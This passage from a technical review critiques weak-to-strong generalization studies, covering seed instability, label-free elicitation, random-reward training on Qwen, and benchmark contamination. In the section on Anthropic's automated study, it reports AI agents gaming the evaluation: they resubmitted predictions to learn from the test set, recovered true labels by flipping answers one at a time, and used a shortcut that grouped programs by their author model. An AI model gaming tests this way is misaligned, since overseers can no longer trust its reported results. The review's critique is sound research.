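Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, added a second reference point, a copy of the strong model trained on true labels. They used 15 of the original language tasks and paired four supervisors of one to three billion parameters with three students of seven to nine billion, for 12 pairs and 180 training runs. As in the original experiment, they split the training data between supervisor and student. They trained the reference model on the supervisor's half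 and the student on the other half, using the confidence loss for the student. They then sorted the test items into four groups by whether the supervisor and the reference model were each right, and measured the student's accuracy in each group.

Goel and colleagues measured the strong model's starting accuracy by training a classifier head on it, which gave 75.1% on average. The supervisor averaged 79.2%, the student 82.5% and the truth-trained model 86.3%. At least one of the supervisor and the truth-trained model was right on 89.2% of the items. The size of each group of items follows by subtraction. For example, the supervisor was right and the truth-trained model wrong on 89.2 − 86.3 = 2.9% of the items.

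| Supervisor | Truth-trained model | Share of test items | Student's accuracy on test items | Student's accuracy on its own training items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 76.3% | 97.2% | 98.5% |
| Wrong | Right | 10.0% | 71.9% | 56.4% |
| Right | Wrong | 2.9% | 42.2% | 59.0% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10.8% | 12.2% | 8.8% |

The student beat its supervisor by 7.4 − 4.1 = 3.3 points. With the truth-trained model as the ceiling, the gap is 11.2 − 4.1 = 7.1 points and PGR is 3.3/7.1, or 46%. Goel and colleagues propose a higher ceiling, which counts an item as attainable if either the supervisor or the truth-trained model gets it right. The gap is then 10.0 points and PGR falls to 33%.

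The higher ceiling is too generous because a student could reach it only by knowing, on every item, which of the two models to believe. If coin flips replaced the supervisor's answers on yes-or-no items, they would be correct on half of the 13.7% that the truth-trained model misses. The combined ceiling would then be about 93%, above the 89.2% with a real supervisor. A high combined ceiling therefore doesn't show that the supervisor has knowledge to pass on, and the 46% is the more meaningful figure.

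Most of the student's advantage comes from items that the truth-trained model got right and the supervisor got wrong. The student answered 71.9% of these correctly, which adds about 7.2 points to its accuracy on the whole test set. Goel and colleagues attribute this entirely to elicitation, since the supervisor was wrong on all of them. But a student can also get such items right by recall, or by learning the regular part of the weak labels, as in the string-sorting example. The 71.9% therefore combines correct answers that could come from any of three of the four explanations.

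The 42.2% covers far fewer items and adds about 1.2 points over the whole test set. If the student had got all of these items wrong, the gain would have been roughly 2 points instead of 3.3. Complementary knowledge on these items could therefore have contributed at most about 1.2 points on average, assuming that the whole 42.2% came from the supervisor.

### Whether the 42.2% must come from the supervisor

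Goel and colleagues argue that when the student correctly answers items that the strong model trained on true labels got wrong, it can only have learned those answers from the supervisor. They reason that the truth-trained model shows what the strong model can do with the best available labels. Their conclusion would follow if every strong model trained on true labels made the same mistakes.

Two fine-tuning runs on the same data can give different answers because fine-tuning involves chance, for instance in the order of the training examples. Researchers control this chance with a random seed. Du and Nguyen (2023), in *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning*, point out that two runs can have the same accuracy and still differ on individual items. On a yes-or-no task, whenever a second run changes an answer that the first run got wrong, the new answer is right. A second truth-trained run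 would therefore also score above zero on the items that the supervisor got right and the first truth-trained run got wrong, without having learned anything from the supervisor.

Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, provide figures from which to estimate how large this effect is. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older and much smaller language model, five times on each task and changed only the seed. For each pair of runs they measured the share of items that both got right. Subtracting this from the average accuracy gives the share that one run got right and the other got wrong. Dividing by the average error rate gives the fraction of one run's mistakes that another run corrects:

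- BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage): 17%
- SST-2 (whether a film review is positive): 27%
- WiC (whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences): 33%
- MultiRC (checking proposed answers about a passage): 57%

Goel and colleagues used all four tasks. A failed run probably inflated the MultiRC figure, since accuracy on that task had a standard deviation of 12 points across seeds. The other three figures are low enough to allow for complementary knowledge, but they come from a different model and from runs that used the same training data.

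Goel and colleagues measured this instability and found that 10 to 11% of predictions flip when a model trains on the other half of the data. They also report that the student got about 12% of the items right where both reference models were wrong. They take these figures to mean that chance explains little of the 42.2%. But the flip rate applies to all test items, most of which the model gets right every time, and flips are much more common among its mistakes. Suppose the strong model changes its answer on 10 to 11% of all items and is equally accurate on both runs. Half of the changes, or 5 to 5.5% of the items, must then go from wrong to right. The model was wrong on 13.7% of the items in the first run, so the second run would correct 36 to 40% of its mistakes. This is a rough estimate, since the reported rate covers weak models as well as strong ones, but it is close enough to 42.2% that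 chance may explain much of that figure.

The 12% is a poor baseline too. Items that two models both get wrong are likely to be especially hard or to have a wrong recorded answer. The student had also learned from a supervisor that was wrong on these items, which would push it towards the same mistakes. Neither problem applies to items that the supervisor got right, so a second truth-trained run could well score higher than 12% on them.

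Some evidence, however, suggests that the student picked up real knowledge from the supervisor. When the supervisor and the truth-trained model disagree on a yes-or-no item, the student's answer must match one of them. It matched the supervisor's on 42.2% of the disagreements in which the supervisor was right, but on only 28.1% of those in which the supervisor was wrong. Blind imitation would make these rates equal. However, unstable mistakes in the truth-trained model would also produce the difference.

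The results for individual pairs are also mixed. Averaged over supervisors, the three strong models scored 47%, 41% and 38% on the items that only the supervisor got right. That spread fits the instability explanation, since some models may change their answers more readily than others. Averaged over students, the score was 40 to 41% with three of the supervisors and 46% with Microsoft's phi-2. The students may have learned more from phi-2's labels, but they also scored lowest with phi-2 on the items that the supervisor got wrong and the truth-trained model got right, which suggests that they imitated this supervisor more in general.

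The missing control is a set of additional truth-trained strong models. They should train on the same half of the data as the student, with the same settings, and differ from each other only in the seed. Some would be used to sort the test items into groups, and the rest would be scored on the items that only the supervisor got right. If the scored models get about 40%, the student's 42.2% is no evidence of complementary knowledge. If they get 15%, some 27 points need another explanation.

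A second control would train another student on labels with the same error rate as the supervisor's, but with the errors placed at random. This would rule out the effect of label noise itself, which may make a student's answers less stable. If the original student still does better than this one on the items that only its supervisor got right, it has probably learned something specific to that supervisor. Both controls need many runs because, with 5,000 test items, the 2.9% group holds only about 145, so a single score of 42% has a standard error of about 4 points.

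It would also help to score the strong model on each group before it trains on weak labels. If it already got 60% of the items right in the group where the student later scored 71.9%, training would have added only about 12 points there.

### Differences between the models as a predictor

Goel and colleagues have a second argument for complementary knowledge, which does not depend on the four groups. If the supervisor has something to teach, students should improve more when the two models make different mistakes. They measured this with a score that compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance:

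similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose one model is right on 80% of yes-or-no items and another on 75%. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 65% of the items. If they actually agree on 79%, their similarity is (0.79 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.4. The full version of this measure uses the probabilities the models give each answer instead of their final choices.

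Across the 180 combinations of task and model pair, similarity between the supervisor and student before training correlated at −0.85 with the student's improvement, so students tended to improve more when the two models were less alike. This improvement is measured from the student's own starting accuracy, so unlike the weak-to-strong gain, it includes whatever the student needed to catch up with its supervisor. When Goel and colleagues controlled for the difference in accuracy between the supervisor and the untrained student, the correlation shrank to −0.35. Similarity then accounts for about 12% of the remaining variation, compared with 72% before.

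Even the smaller correlation may not reflect complementary knowledge. A strong model that can do a task but has not yet been shown what it involves will answer almost at random, so its answers will have little in common with its supervisor's. It will also improve a lot once the weak labels elicit that ability. Elicitation would then make low similarity go with large improvements. Similarity also depended mostly on the task and varied little between model pairs, so the 180 points behave more like 15 independent ones. Goel and colleagues left out several weaker supervisors after some of those supervisors' students lost accuracy in training.

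Error correction predicts the same pattern. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) proves, in a simplified mathematical setting, that the weak-to-strong gain grows as the supervisor and student become less similar, and part of the gain in that setting comes from the student passing on less of the supervisor's random error. The correlation therefore gives little evidence about which mechanism is at work, but it is useful for predicting where weak labels will help. This matters in practice because Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

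### Estimating what the student already knows

The four groups depend on a truth-trained model, which may have learned some of its answers from the true labels. One could instead estimate, for each question, whether the strong model could answer it before it was given any labels for the task. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026; first released in November 2025) did this with a classifier that predicts whether the model can answer correctly.

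The classifier was trained on the strong model's answers to questions from a different dataset, which were checked against the true labels. Questions the model got right were labeled as known, and the rest as unknown. On SciQ, a version of the classifier gave a 99.6% chance that the model could correctly judge whether "cancer" is the disease that occurs when the cell cycle is no longer regulated. It gave only a 13.4% chance for whether "acid snow" is what forms when nitrogen and sulfur oxides dissolve in rain.

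They used these estimates to choose the student's training labels. The student trained on its own answer where the estimated chance was above 80%, and otherwise on the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions. The student was Qwen-14B and the supervisor was the much smaller Qwen-1.8B, both from Alibaba.

| Training method | PGR on SciQ | PGR on BoolQ | PGR on CosmosQA |
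|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning on weak labels | 45% | 18% | 21% |
| Confidence loss | 59% | 33% | 21% |
| Classifier trained alongside, but not used to choose labels | 64% | 33% | 30% |
| Full method | 71% | 41% | 45% |

So the student's own answers were often better training labels than the supervisor's, as we would expect from recall and elicitation. But the classifier needs true labels from another dataset, in this case a set of school science questions called ARC. Training on those labels alongside the weak ones raised PGR by itself, so some of the improvement may come from outside information. The SciQ figures also rest on small differences. The performance gap there was 9.6 points, and the full method scored 90.6%, compared with 90.0% without using the classifier to choose labels.

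An investigator could use the same classifier to split up the gain. Improvement on questions the student could already answer would suggest recall or elicitation, while improvement on the rest would leave more room for learning from the labels. The split would be imprecise because the model gets half of its guesses right on yes-or-no questions, and the classifier learns to count some of these correct guesses as knowledge.

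It also depends on the test questions resembling the classifier's training questions. Lang, Huang and Li measured the chance that the classifier ranks a question the model gets right above one the model gets wrong, where guessing would score 50%. Trained on ARC, the classifier scored 89% on SciQ but only 48% on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. Training it on GSM8K raised its score there to only 69%.

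### What the student inherits from its supervisor

Knowing which items the supervisor gets right still doesn't settle what the student will learn from it. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, analyse this for linear students and squared error. As in Charikar and colleagues' theorem, training picks the function closest to the supervisor's labels among those the student can express. The supervisor's error then splits into a part that the student can express, and so inherits, and a part that it can't express and filters out. They show that

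gain = filtered part of the supervisor's error − error of a student trained on true labels

Two equally accurate supervisors can produce different gains. Suppose each has an error of 5, and a student trained on true labels would have an error of 1. If the student filters out 4 of the first supervisor's 5, the remaining 1 adds to its own 1, so it ends with an error of 2, a gain of 3. If it filters out only 1 of the second supervisor's 5, the remaining 4 adds to its own 1, so it ends with an error of 5 and gains nothing.

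Li and Cai also prove that unlabelled data can't always show which case applies. They construct two sets of true answers that are compatible with the same inputs, supervisors and students. Training on one of the supervisors gives a gain of 3 under the first set and a loss of 1 under the second. Any procedure that must predict without true labels whether training will help is wrong at least half the time under one of the two sets. A limited number of true labels can resolve the question. In their setting, the number needed to choose between supervisors depends on how many supervisors there are and how they differ, not on the size of the student's representation.

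The proofs do not cover ordinary fine-tuning of a language model, which is not linear, and all the experiments use synthetic data. In one experiment, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly in all directions and 0.34 when they were structured. Real supervisors' errors are usually structured, so their accuracy may not predict a student's gains well. The similarity score that Goel and colleagues computed before training may also predict gains poorly, because it counts every disagreement equally, whether or not the student would inherit it. Their four-group breakdown avoids this problem because it compares the trained student's answers with true labels.

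## Removing the supervisor's information to see what gain remains

After measuring what the strong model can do without weak supervision, an investigator can test the supervision itself by keeping the questions, training method and number of examples the same but replacing the supervisor's labels with ones that carry no information about the truth. The new labels can come from coin flips or from shuffling the supervisor's labels among the questions. Shuffling also preserves the share of "yes" labels. In the most thorough version, the student receives no labels and produces its own.

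Suppose the untrained strong model scores 55%, the supervisor 70%, the student trained on weak labels 78%, and a control student trained on shuffled labels 74%. The student improved by 23 points over the untrained model, and the control student improved by 19 without any information from the supervisor. The control student also beats the supervisor by 4 points, which is half of the 8-point weak-to-strong gain. The student may have gained the other 4 points by learning something from the labels, or the labels may only have helped it identify more clearly which of its abilities the task required.

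A low score from a control student is also ambiguous. Fine-tuning on random labels penalizes every confident answer, so it can suppress knowledge that a gentler method would bring out. The student may also find the right distinction but attach it to the wrong words. Suppose it can separate true items from false ones with 85% accuracy, but nothing indicates whether "yes" means true or false. It will score 85% half the time and 15% the other half, for an average of 50%. One bit of information from the supervisor would then raise the average score by 35 points without teaching the student anything about the subject.

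### Random labels in a prompt

Prompting with random labels avoids the damage that fine-tuning on them can do. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues put randomly labelled examples in the prompts of Llama 3.1 models that had only been pretrained. Four such examples raised accuracy by about 10 points on GSM8K, where the model judges solutions to school maths problems, and by about 13 on TruthfulQA, where it judges claims that touch on common misconceptions. On Alpaca, where the model picks the better of two chatbot replies, one randomly labelled example brought accuracy within a point of prompting with correct labels.

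Shrivastava and colleagues estimate that random labels recovered 53–93% of the gap between prompting with no examples and prompting with many correct ones. The rest of the gap depended on the labels. On GSM8K, accuracy levelled off at about 61% with random labels but reached about 68% with 16 correct ones. On a fourth task, guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote, prompting with random labels did clearly worse than prompting with no examples.

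### Labels the model produces for itself

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, removed the supervisor altogether. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels that the pretrained model finds easy to predict from one another. Each candidate set gets the score

U = α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

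where yᵢ is the label of example xᵢ, P is the probability the model gives it, and α sets how much predictability counts against consistency. The contradictions come from simple rules, such as that two different answers to a maths problem can't both be right. Without such rules, the search can end up giving every example the same label, which is perfectly predictable and useless.

The search starts from a few random labels, typically eight. It then picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, repairs any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score rises. Early on it sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, so that it can recover from a bad start. Starting from eight wrong labels reduced accuracy on TruthfulQA only moderately. The prompts end in "True" or "False", and the model has already learned what those words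 mean, which probably keeps the search from settling on the right distinction with the labels reversed.

The results came close to those from true labels:

| Task | Accuracy with the model's own labels | With true labels | With ordinary human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (Llama 3.1 8B) | 77.0% | 78.1% | – |
| TruthfulQA (Llama 3.1 70B) | 90.9% | 92.0% | – |
| Alpaca (70B) | 68.0% | – | 65.5% |
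| Author's gender (70B) | 79.7% | 80.5% | – |

On the last task, five human annotators were right only about 60% of the time. If a model can reach 80% without labels, reaching 80% after training on those annotators' labels would not show that it had learned anything from them.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues also built a task that their method should fail. They generated pairs of poems in which exactly one mentioned the sun, and counted that one as better. The model was told only to judge which poem was better, and the search did no better than guessing. Labels from someone who liked poems about the sun could easily have taught the model this preference. The search could not elicit it because nothing in pretraining would have led the model to favor such poems.

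A large-scale test had a more mixed result. The group labelled 5,000 pairs of chatbot replies with Claude Sonnet 4's own judgements, trained a reward model on them, and used it to train an assistant. On average, the assistant matched one trained with production-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. But in a direct comparison of the reward models, the one trained on 5,000 human labels was better on average. The human-label model also scored 66% on two hard test sets where most of the reward models were close to guessing. In this comparison, the human labels contributed something that the model's own labels did not bring out.

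### How far the label-free results can be trusted

The method uses some outside information even though it uses no labels. On TruthfulQA, it counts labels as consistent only if answers with the same label also have the same true label, as Shrivastava and colleagues point out. This gives the search information about which answers to a question are true or false together, so one obviously false answer can settle several doubtful ones. This can't account for the whole result, since Wen, Ankner and colleagues found only moderately lower accuracy on TruthfulQA when they dropped the consistency rules.

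Reproducing the search has also proved difficult. Shrivastava and colleagues ran the official code with settings that the original researchers confirmed. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples, and someone without true labels would not know when to stop. On the gender task, accuracy peaked at about 65%.

Much simpler methods nearly matched the published results. One was bootstrapping, in which the model labels some examples, sees those labels in its next prompt, and labels again. So the main finding, that these tasks need few or no true labels, doesn't depend on the search, but it does depend on the size of the training set. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the set from about 2,000 to about 30,000 examples, training on true labels improved much more than the label-free methods did. They think the larger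 runs taught the model something new. If so, a strong ceiling from a large training set would overstate the model's pretrained ability.

None of this separates elicitation from recall. Wen, Ankner and colleagues could not search Llama's pretraining data, but gave several reasons to doubt that leaked answers explain their results. One is that Llama scored close to guessing when prompted without examples. This is weak evidence, because a model that remembers the answers may still score badly until it understands the format. Their prompts also ended in a stray space, which could also have lowered the score, since Shrivastava and colleagues found that it makes Llama more inclined to continue with a number than a word. Wen, Ankner and colleagues had also turned the original questions into true-or-false judgements, but a model that remembers the answer to a maths problem can use it to check someone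 else's solution. A better argument is that the Claude experiment used production training data that was not in the model's pretraining.

Later work clarifies the method's dependence on familiar concepts. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats ICM and bootstrapping as ways of finding the answers that are jointly most likely under the pretrained model. That objective doesn't refer to truth, so it should lead to true answers only where truth is the easiest pattern for the model to use.

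Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested this with bootstrapping and several kinds of probe, though not with ICM. They took pairs of maths solutions, one right and one wrong, and added a line to the prompt in which a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. By comparison, most methods lost less than 5 points with extra punctuation in one of the solutions, and less than 2 with a change of verb tense. On political statements, when the prompt asked whether a claim was factually correct, every method but one produced labels that matched the speaker's politics better than the facts.

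They also mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no true or false answer. The methods' scores were about as confident for the opinions as for the maths. An investigator running the label-free control therefore can't use the model's confidence to tell whether it has found the intended concept, or even whether the question has an answer.

These failures show that a weak supervisor can help without being very accurate, by indicating which of the student's concepts to use. The weak labels did this in the pirate example from Somerstep and colleagues. Labels that are right 70% of the time could likewise help a student distinguish truth from political leaning, provided the supervisor's mistakes aren't correlated with political leaning.

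### Random rewards and Qwen's mathematics scores

Reinforcement learning allows a version of the control in which the student receives uninformative feedback. In the usual set-up for mathematics, the model writes several solutions to each problem and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes the solutions that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

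*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced the checker with a series of worse ones, ending with a coin flip. The study trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, and tested it on MATH-500, a public set of 500 competition-style problems. The model scored 49.4% before training.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 points |
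| The model's own most common answer | +27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| Nothing (a coin flip) | +21.4 |
| Putting the answer in the required box | +13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin flip carry no information about the right answer, unlike wrong answers, which are often close to it. These random rewards still produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. But Llama and OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gained little from random rewards or got worse.

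Since rewards are relative to the group's average, coin-flip rewards should push the model equally in all directions. Shao and colleagues suggested that a limit in the algorithm upsets this balance by stopping any piece of text from becoming more than, say, 1.2 times as likely in one round of updates. A word with a probability of 0.5 reaches the limit at 0.6, but a word at 0.9 would have to reach 1.08, which is impossible. The limit therefore holds back only unlikely text, and over many updates the model does more of what it already tended to do.

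Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, although it could not run the code. It was right on 60.9% of the problems where it wrote code and 28.0% of the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of solutions with code to as much as 95.6%. If the new solutions with code were as accurate as the earlier ones with code, overall accuracy would rise by 10 points to about 59.5%. This increase would account for roughly half of the 21.4-point gain.

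Prompting could produce much of the gain without any training. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points. The same group reported in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* that a meaningless prompt of placeholder text raised it by 19.4. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that training meant to improve reasoning should at least beat the gains from prompting alone. By that standard, most of the random-reward gain corrects a starting score that understated the model's ability.

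### Whether Qwen remembered the questions

A habit of writing code explains how the model's answers changed, but the model may have been remembering the solutions it wrote. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by giving models the first part of a benchmark question and letting them continue. One prompt stopped at "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B supplied the rest of the question, about 2²⁴ being a perfect nth power, and went on to the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B made up a different question.

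The table gives the share of questions that each model completed word for word from the first 60%:

| Test set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC (83 competition problems) | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 (30 competition problems) | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 (30 problems) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% | 0% |

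The sharp drop on newer problems suggests that Qwen isn't just good at guessing how maths questions end. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 questions correctly after seeing only 60% of the text, so it could have recalled a large share of its correct answers from memory. This figure is only a rough measure of recall, because the opening of a question is sometimes enough to work out the answer, and a full question may prompt the model to recall a solution that a truncated one doesn't.

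Wu and colleagues then repeated the reinforcement learning on problems that Qwen could not have seen. A program generated arithmetic expressions from random numbers, each taking 5 or 10 steps to calculate. For each length, they trained on 700 problems and tested on 300. Because the answers had many decimal places, the reward measured how close the model came. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B until it did better than the best of 16 attempts by the model before this training. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance.

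They concluded that contamination, rather than Qwen's strength in mathematics, explains the gains on MATH-500. The experiment is weaker evidence for this than the truncated questions, because it changed the kind of task as well as its novelty. Long arithmetic leaves little choice of approach, so a model that had improved by settling on a better approach would also gain little there. AIME 2025 is a closer comparison, since its problems resemble the older ones and date from after the models' training data. On AIME 2024, random rewards had raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points. On AIME 2025, Shao and colleagues found changes of between −0.4 and +4.5 points with every type of reward except correct rewards. A change of 4.5 points on a 30-problem set is about one and a half problems, so recall remains the better explanation for most of the gain on the older benchmarks.

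Shao and colleagues found, however, that Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept its accuracy when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which a model that had only stored the answers could not do. When they retold the problems with a different story, it stopped using code. The model seems to have memorized solution methods together with the wording that triggers them, which puts this behavior somewhere between recall and elicitation.

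### Random rewards on new problems

Later papers disagreed about how much of the effect contamination explains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argued that random and incorrect rewards switch Qwen from general reasoning to retrieving stored answers. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) reported gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, another model family from Alibaba, and calculated that the algorithm's limit has too small an effect to explain them. They proposed that an accurate model benefits because it writes few wrong solutions that could be rewarded by chance.

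Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used newly generated arithmetic word problems, so the model could not have memorized them. They also proved that coin-flip rewards carry no information about which solutions are correct, so any gain must come from the model's starting state and the prompts, as long as nobody uses the true answers to choose between runs. They applied the test to versions of OLMo 2 7B saved at different points in its training.

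| Point in OLMo 2's training | Average gain with correct rewards | Average gain with random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining (34 billion tokens) | +0.4 points | +0.5 |
| End of main pretraining (3.9 trillion tokens) | +79.5 | +4.3 |
| Shortly into the next stage (5 billion tokens more) | – | +26.8 |

The last stage uses a smaller, curated mixture with more task-focused data. The average gain of 26.8 points came mostly from four of eight runs, which rose from 13.5% to between 59% and 77.5%. The effect was also unstable across twelve versions from this stage. The average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points in only three versions.

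Mao and colleagues then trained two neighbouring versions of the model on the same solutions with the same random rewards. The later version gained 4.5 points on average, compared with 0.6 for the earlier one. With a different set of solutions, the gains were 13.7 and 2.9. Both versions had the same number of wrong solutions that happened to earn a reward, so Chen and colleagues' explanation can't account for the difference. Something the model had learned between the two versions made it more responsive to this training.

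The prompt also mattered. When the researchers replaced each question with random text but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%. Picking the best run requires the true answers, so 68.5% is a poor estimate of what a supervisor without them could achieve. Still, the contrast suggests that telling a model what kind of task to practise can be enough to bring out an ability.

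These results show that random rewards can work without memorized questions. They don't rule out broader pretraining leakage, since the task-focused data may have contained many worked problems of the same type. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, calls the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and algorithm settings. It reports agreement that any reward can look useful on a benchmark older than the model. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends routinely running random rewards as a control, which would also suit weak-to-strong experiments.

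### The automated weak-to-strong study

The experiment in which Anthropic's agents raised PGR to 97%, against 23% for two human researchers, needs such a control. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student Qwen3-4B-Base, and the main task was predicting which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Wen, Qiu and colleagues give pseudocode for five of the agents' methods, though not for the one that reached 97%. It shows how much each method relies on the strong model's own judgement:

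| Method | PGR | What it takes from the strong model | What it takes from the weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency probe with evolutionary refinement | 93% | A candidate "truth" direction in its activations, and answers that stay consistent when the two replies swap places | Which end of the direction means true, how much to trust each example, and a short first round of training |
| Posterior labels | 78% | Its untrained preferences, under several prompts | Evidence to combine with those preferences |
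| Overlap density | 75% | Its internal representations, used to choose examples | All the training labels |
| Two-phase curriculum | 68% | Nothing beyond ordinary training | All the training labels, starting with the most confident |
| Epiplexity | 62% | Its predictions after training on weak labels, and how fast it learned each example | The labels that it then refines |

The two best methods in the table directly use the answers the strong model would give without a supervisor. The posterior method treats both the weak label and the base model's preference as evidence about the true label. If the weak labels were useless, the method would give them almost no weight and train the student on the base model's own preferences, which amounts to unsupervised elicitation. A run with shuffled labels would show how much of the 78% remained. Wen, Qiu and colleagues compared the agents' methods with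 zero-shot prompting and an existing form of unsupervised elicitation, but reported no such run.

The last two methods don't use the untrained model's answers, yet they recovered far more than the human researchers' 23%. Both give more weight to labels that look reliable or easy to learn, so their gains could come from correcting label errors. The gains could also come from cleaner labels eliciting knowledge the model already had from pretraining.

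Two failures give indirect evidence about the role of the base model's predictions. The researchers tried two of the agents' methods from the chat task on mathematics and coding. The 97% method worked on both. The other, which relied heavily on the strong model's zero-shot predictions, worked in mathematics but failed on code, where those predictions were much weaker. Anthropic tried the posterior method on Claude Sonnet 4, where it improved the score by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The researchers traced the problem to the base model's preferences, which were too weak to correct the labels. They suspect they elicited those preferences poorly, because they asked the model for a one-letter choice without letting it reason first. Both failures are what one would expect if these methods mainly elicit the strong model's existing judgement, though the Sonnet test also changed the data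 and the training system.

That judgement may include memorized answers. Wen, Qiu and colleagues state that memorizing pretraining data is not enough to solve their tasks, but they don't describe how they checked. All the sources they name for their test sets are public, and they give neither release dates nor a cutoff for the student's training data. At least one source is older than the student, because part of the mathematics test comes from AIME 2024 and Qwen3 appeared in 2025. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of a fifth of the AIME 2024 questions, and they report similar memorization in the Qwen3 family. The student judged proposed solutions, so a remembered answer would have helped it directly. Memorized preference ratings could have helped in the same way on the chat task, but there is no comparable test of whether the student had seen them.

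The researchers took more visible care to prevent shortcuts in the labels. On the coding task, they balanced correct and incorrect programs at each level of difficulty so that difficulty alone would not predict correctness. But besides running the programs and relying on the most common answer, the agents grouped the programs by which language model had probably written them and worked out which groups were more often correct. This pattern also held in the harder problems meant to test generalization, so good scores there did not expose the shortcut.

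The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they could learn from the test set. One agent trained with many random seeds, kept the model that scored best, used it to train the next generation, and repeated the process. If chance moves a student's accuracy by about 1 point between seeds, and the gap between supervisor and ceiling is 20 points, the best of 20 seeds would have a PGR about 9 percentage points above the average without any better method. Agents also worked out true labels by changing their answer to one test item at a time and checking whether PGR rose. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours of work. The 97% method's score on the chat task is therefore weaker evidence for it than its transfer to mathematics and coding, where the researchers allowed new settings but no changes to the method.

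## Searching the training data for the test

An investigator who has the strong model's training data can check whether a control student could be recalling its answers, but few people have that data. OpenAI has not released the training data for the GPT-4 family, so outsiders can examine the original weak-to-strong results only through less direct tests on the models themselves. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its Olmo models, which allowed a large search of the Olmo 3 data.

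The investigator first searches for matching words, then for similar meanings, and then has a model check the most likely matches. The search should cover the pretraining, fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning data. It should look for the questions the student trains on as well as the test questions, because a student that has memorized the true answers to its training questions can identify which of its weak labels are wrong.

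### Matching runs of words

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens, the units into which a model splits text. The investigator lists every n-gram in a test item and flags any training document that contains one of them. This takes little enough compute to do for a whole corpus.

The result depends heavily on n. With n = 5, the phrase "write a function to find" would match thousands of unrelated programming exercises. With n = 20, the search would miss a copy in which someone had changed one word in every twenty. An item with fewer than n words can't match at all. The SciQ question about radioactive decay is shorter than 13 words, so a 13-gram search would miss the textbook sentence that answers it.

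Developers also use n-gram matching to remove test items from their training data, but they have not agreed on a length. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) lists published lengths of 10 for DeepSeek-R1, 13 for GPT-3 and Olmo 3, and 20 for Claude Opus 4.5. For GPT-4, OpenAI looked for matching 50-character strings. An investigator can use a shorter n than a developer, because an investigator only has to recheck a false match, while a developer loses a training document.

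Word matching finds few semantic duplicates, which are training passages that pose the same problem as a test item in different words. Spiesberger and colleagues used the slower methods described below to collect such passages from Olmo 3's data, then checked how many the developers' filters would have caught. For CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, the best single filter caught 6.5%, and all the filters together caught 10.9%. For MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, the filters together caught 0.6%. Word matching might do better on unfiltered text, because the Olmo team had already run its own 13-gram filter, which may have removed the easiest cases.

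Even exact copies of test questions can end up in training data. The same search found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic puzzles, in the data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning. The Olmo team had reported the model's ZebraLogic score, which rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage. Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies probably caused the rise, though other training in the same stage could have contributed. The Olmo team has since corrected the error.

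### Comparing meanings

An embedding model turns a passage into a list of numbers, and gives similar lists to passages with similar meanings. The usual measure of closeness between two lists a and b is

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

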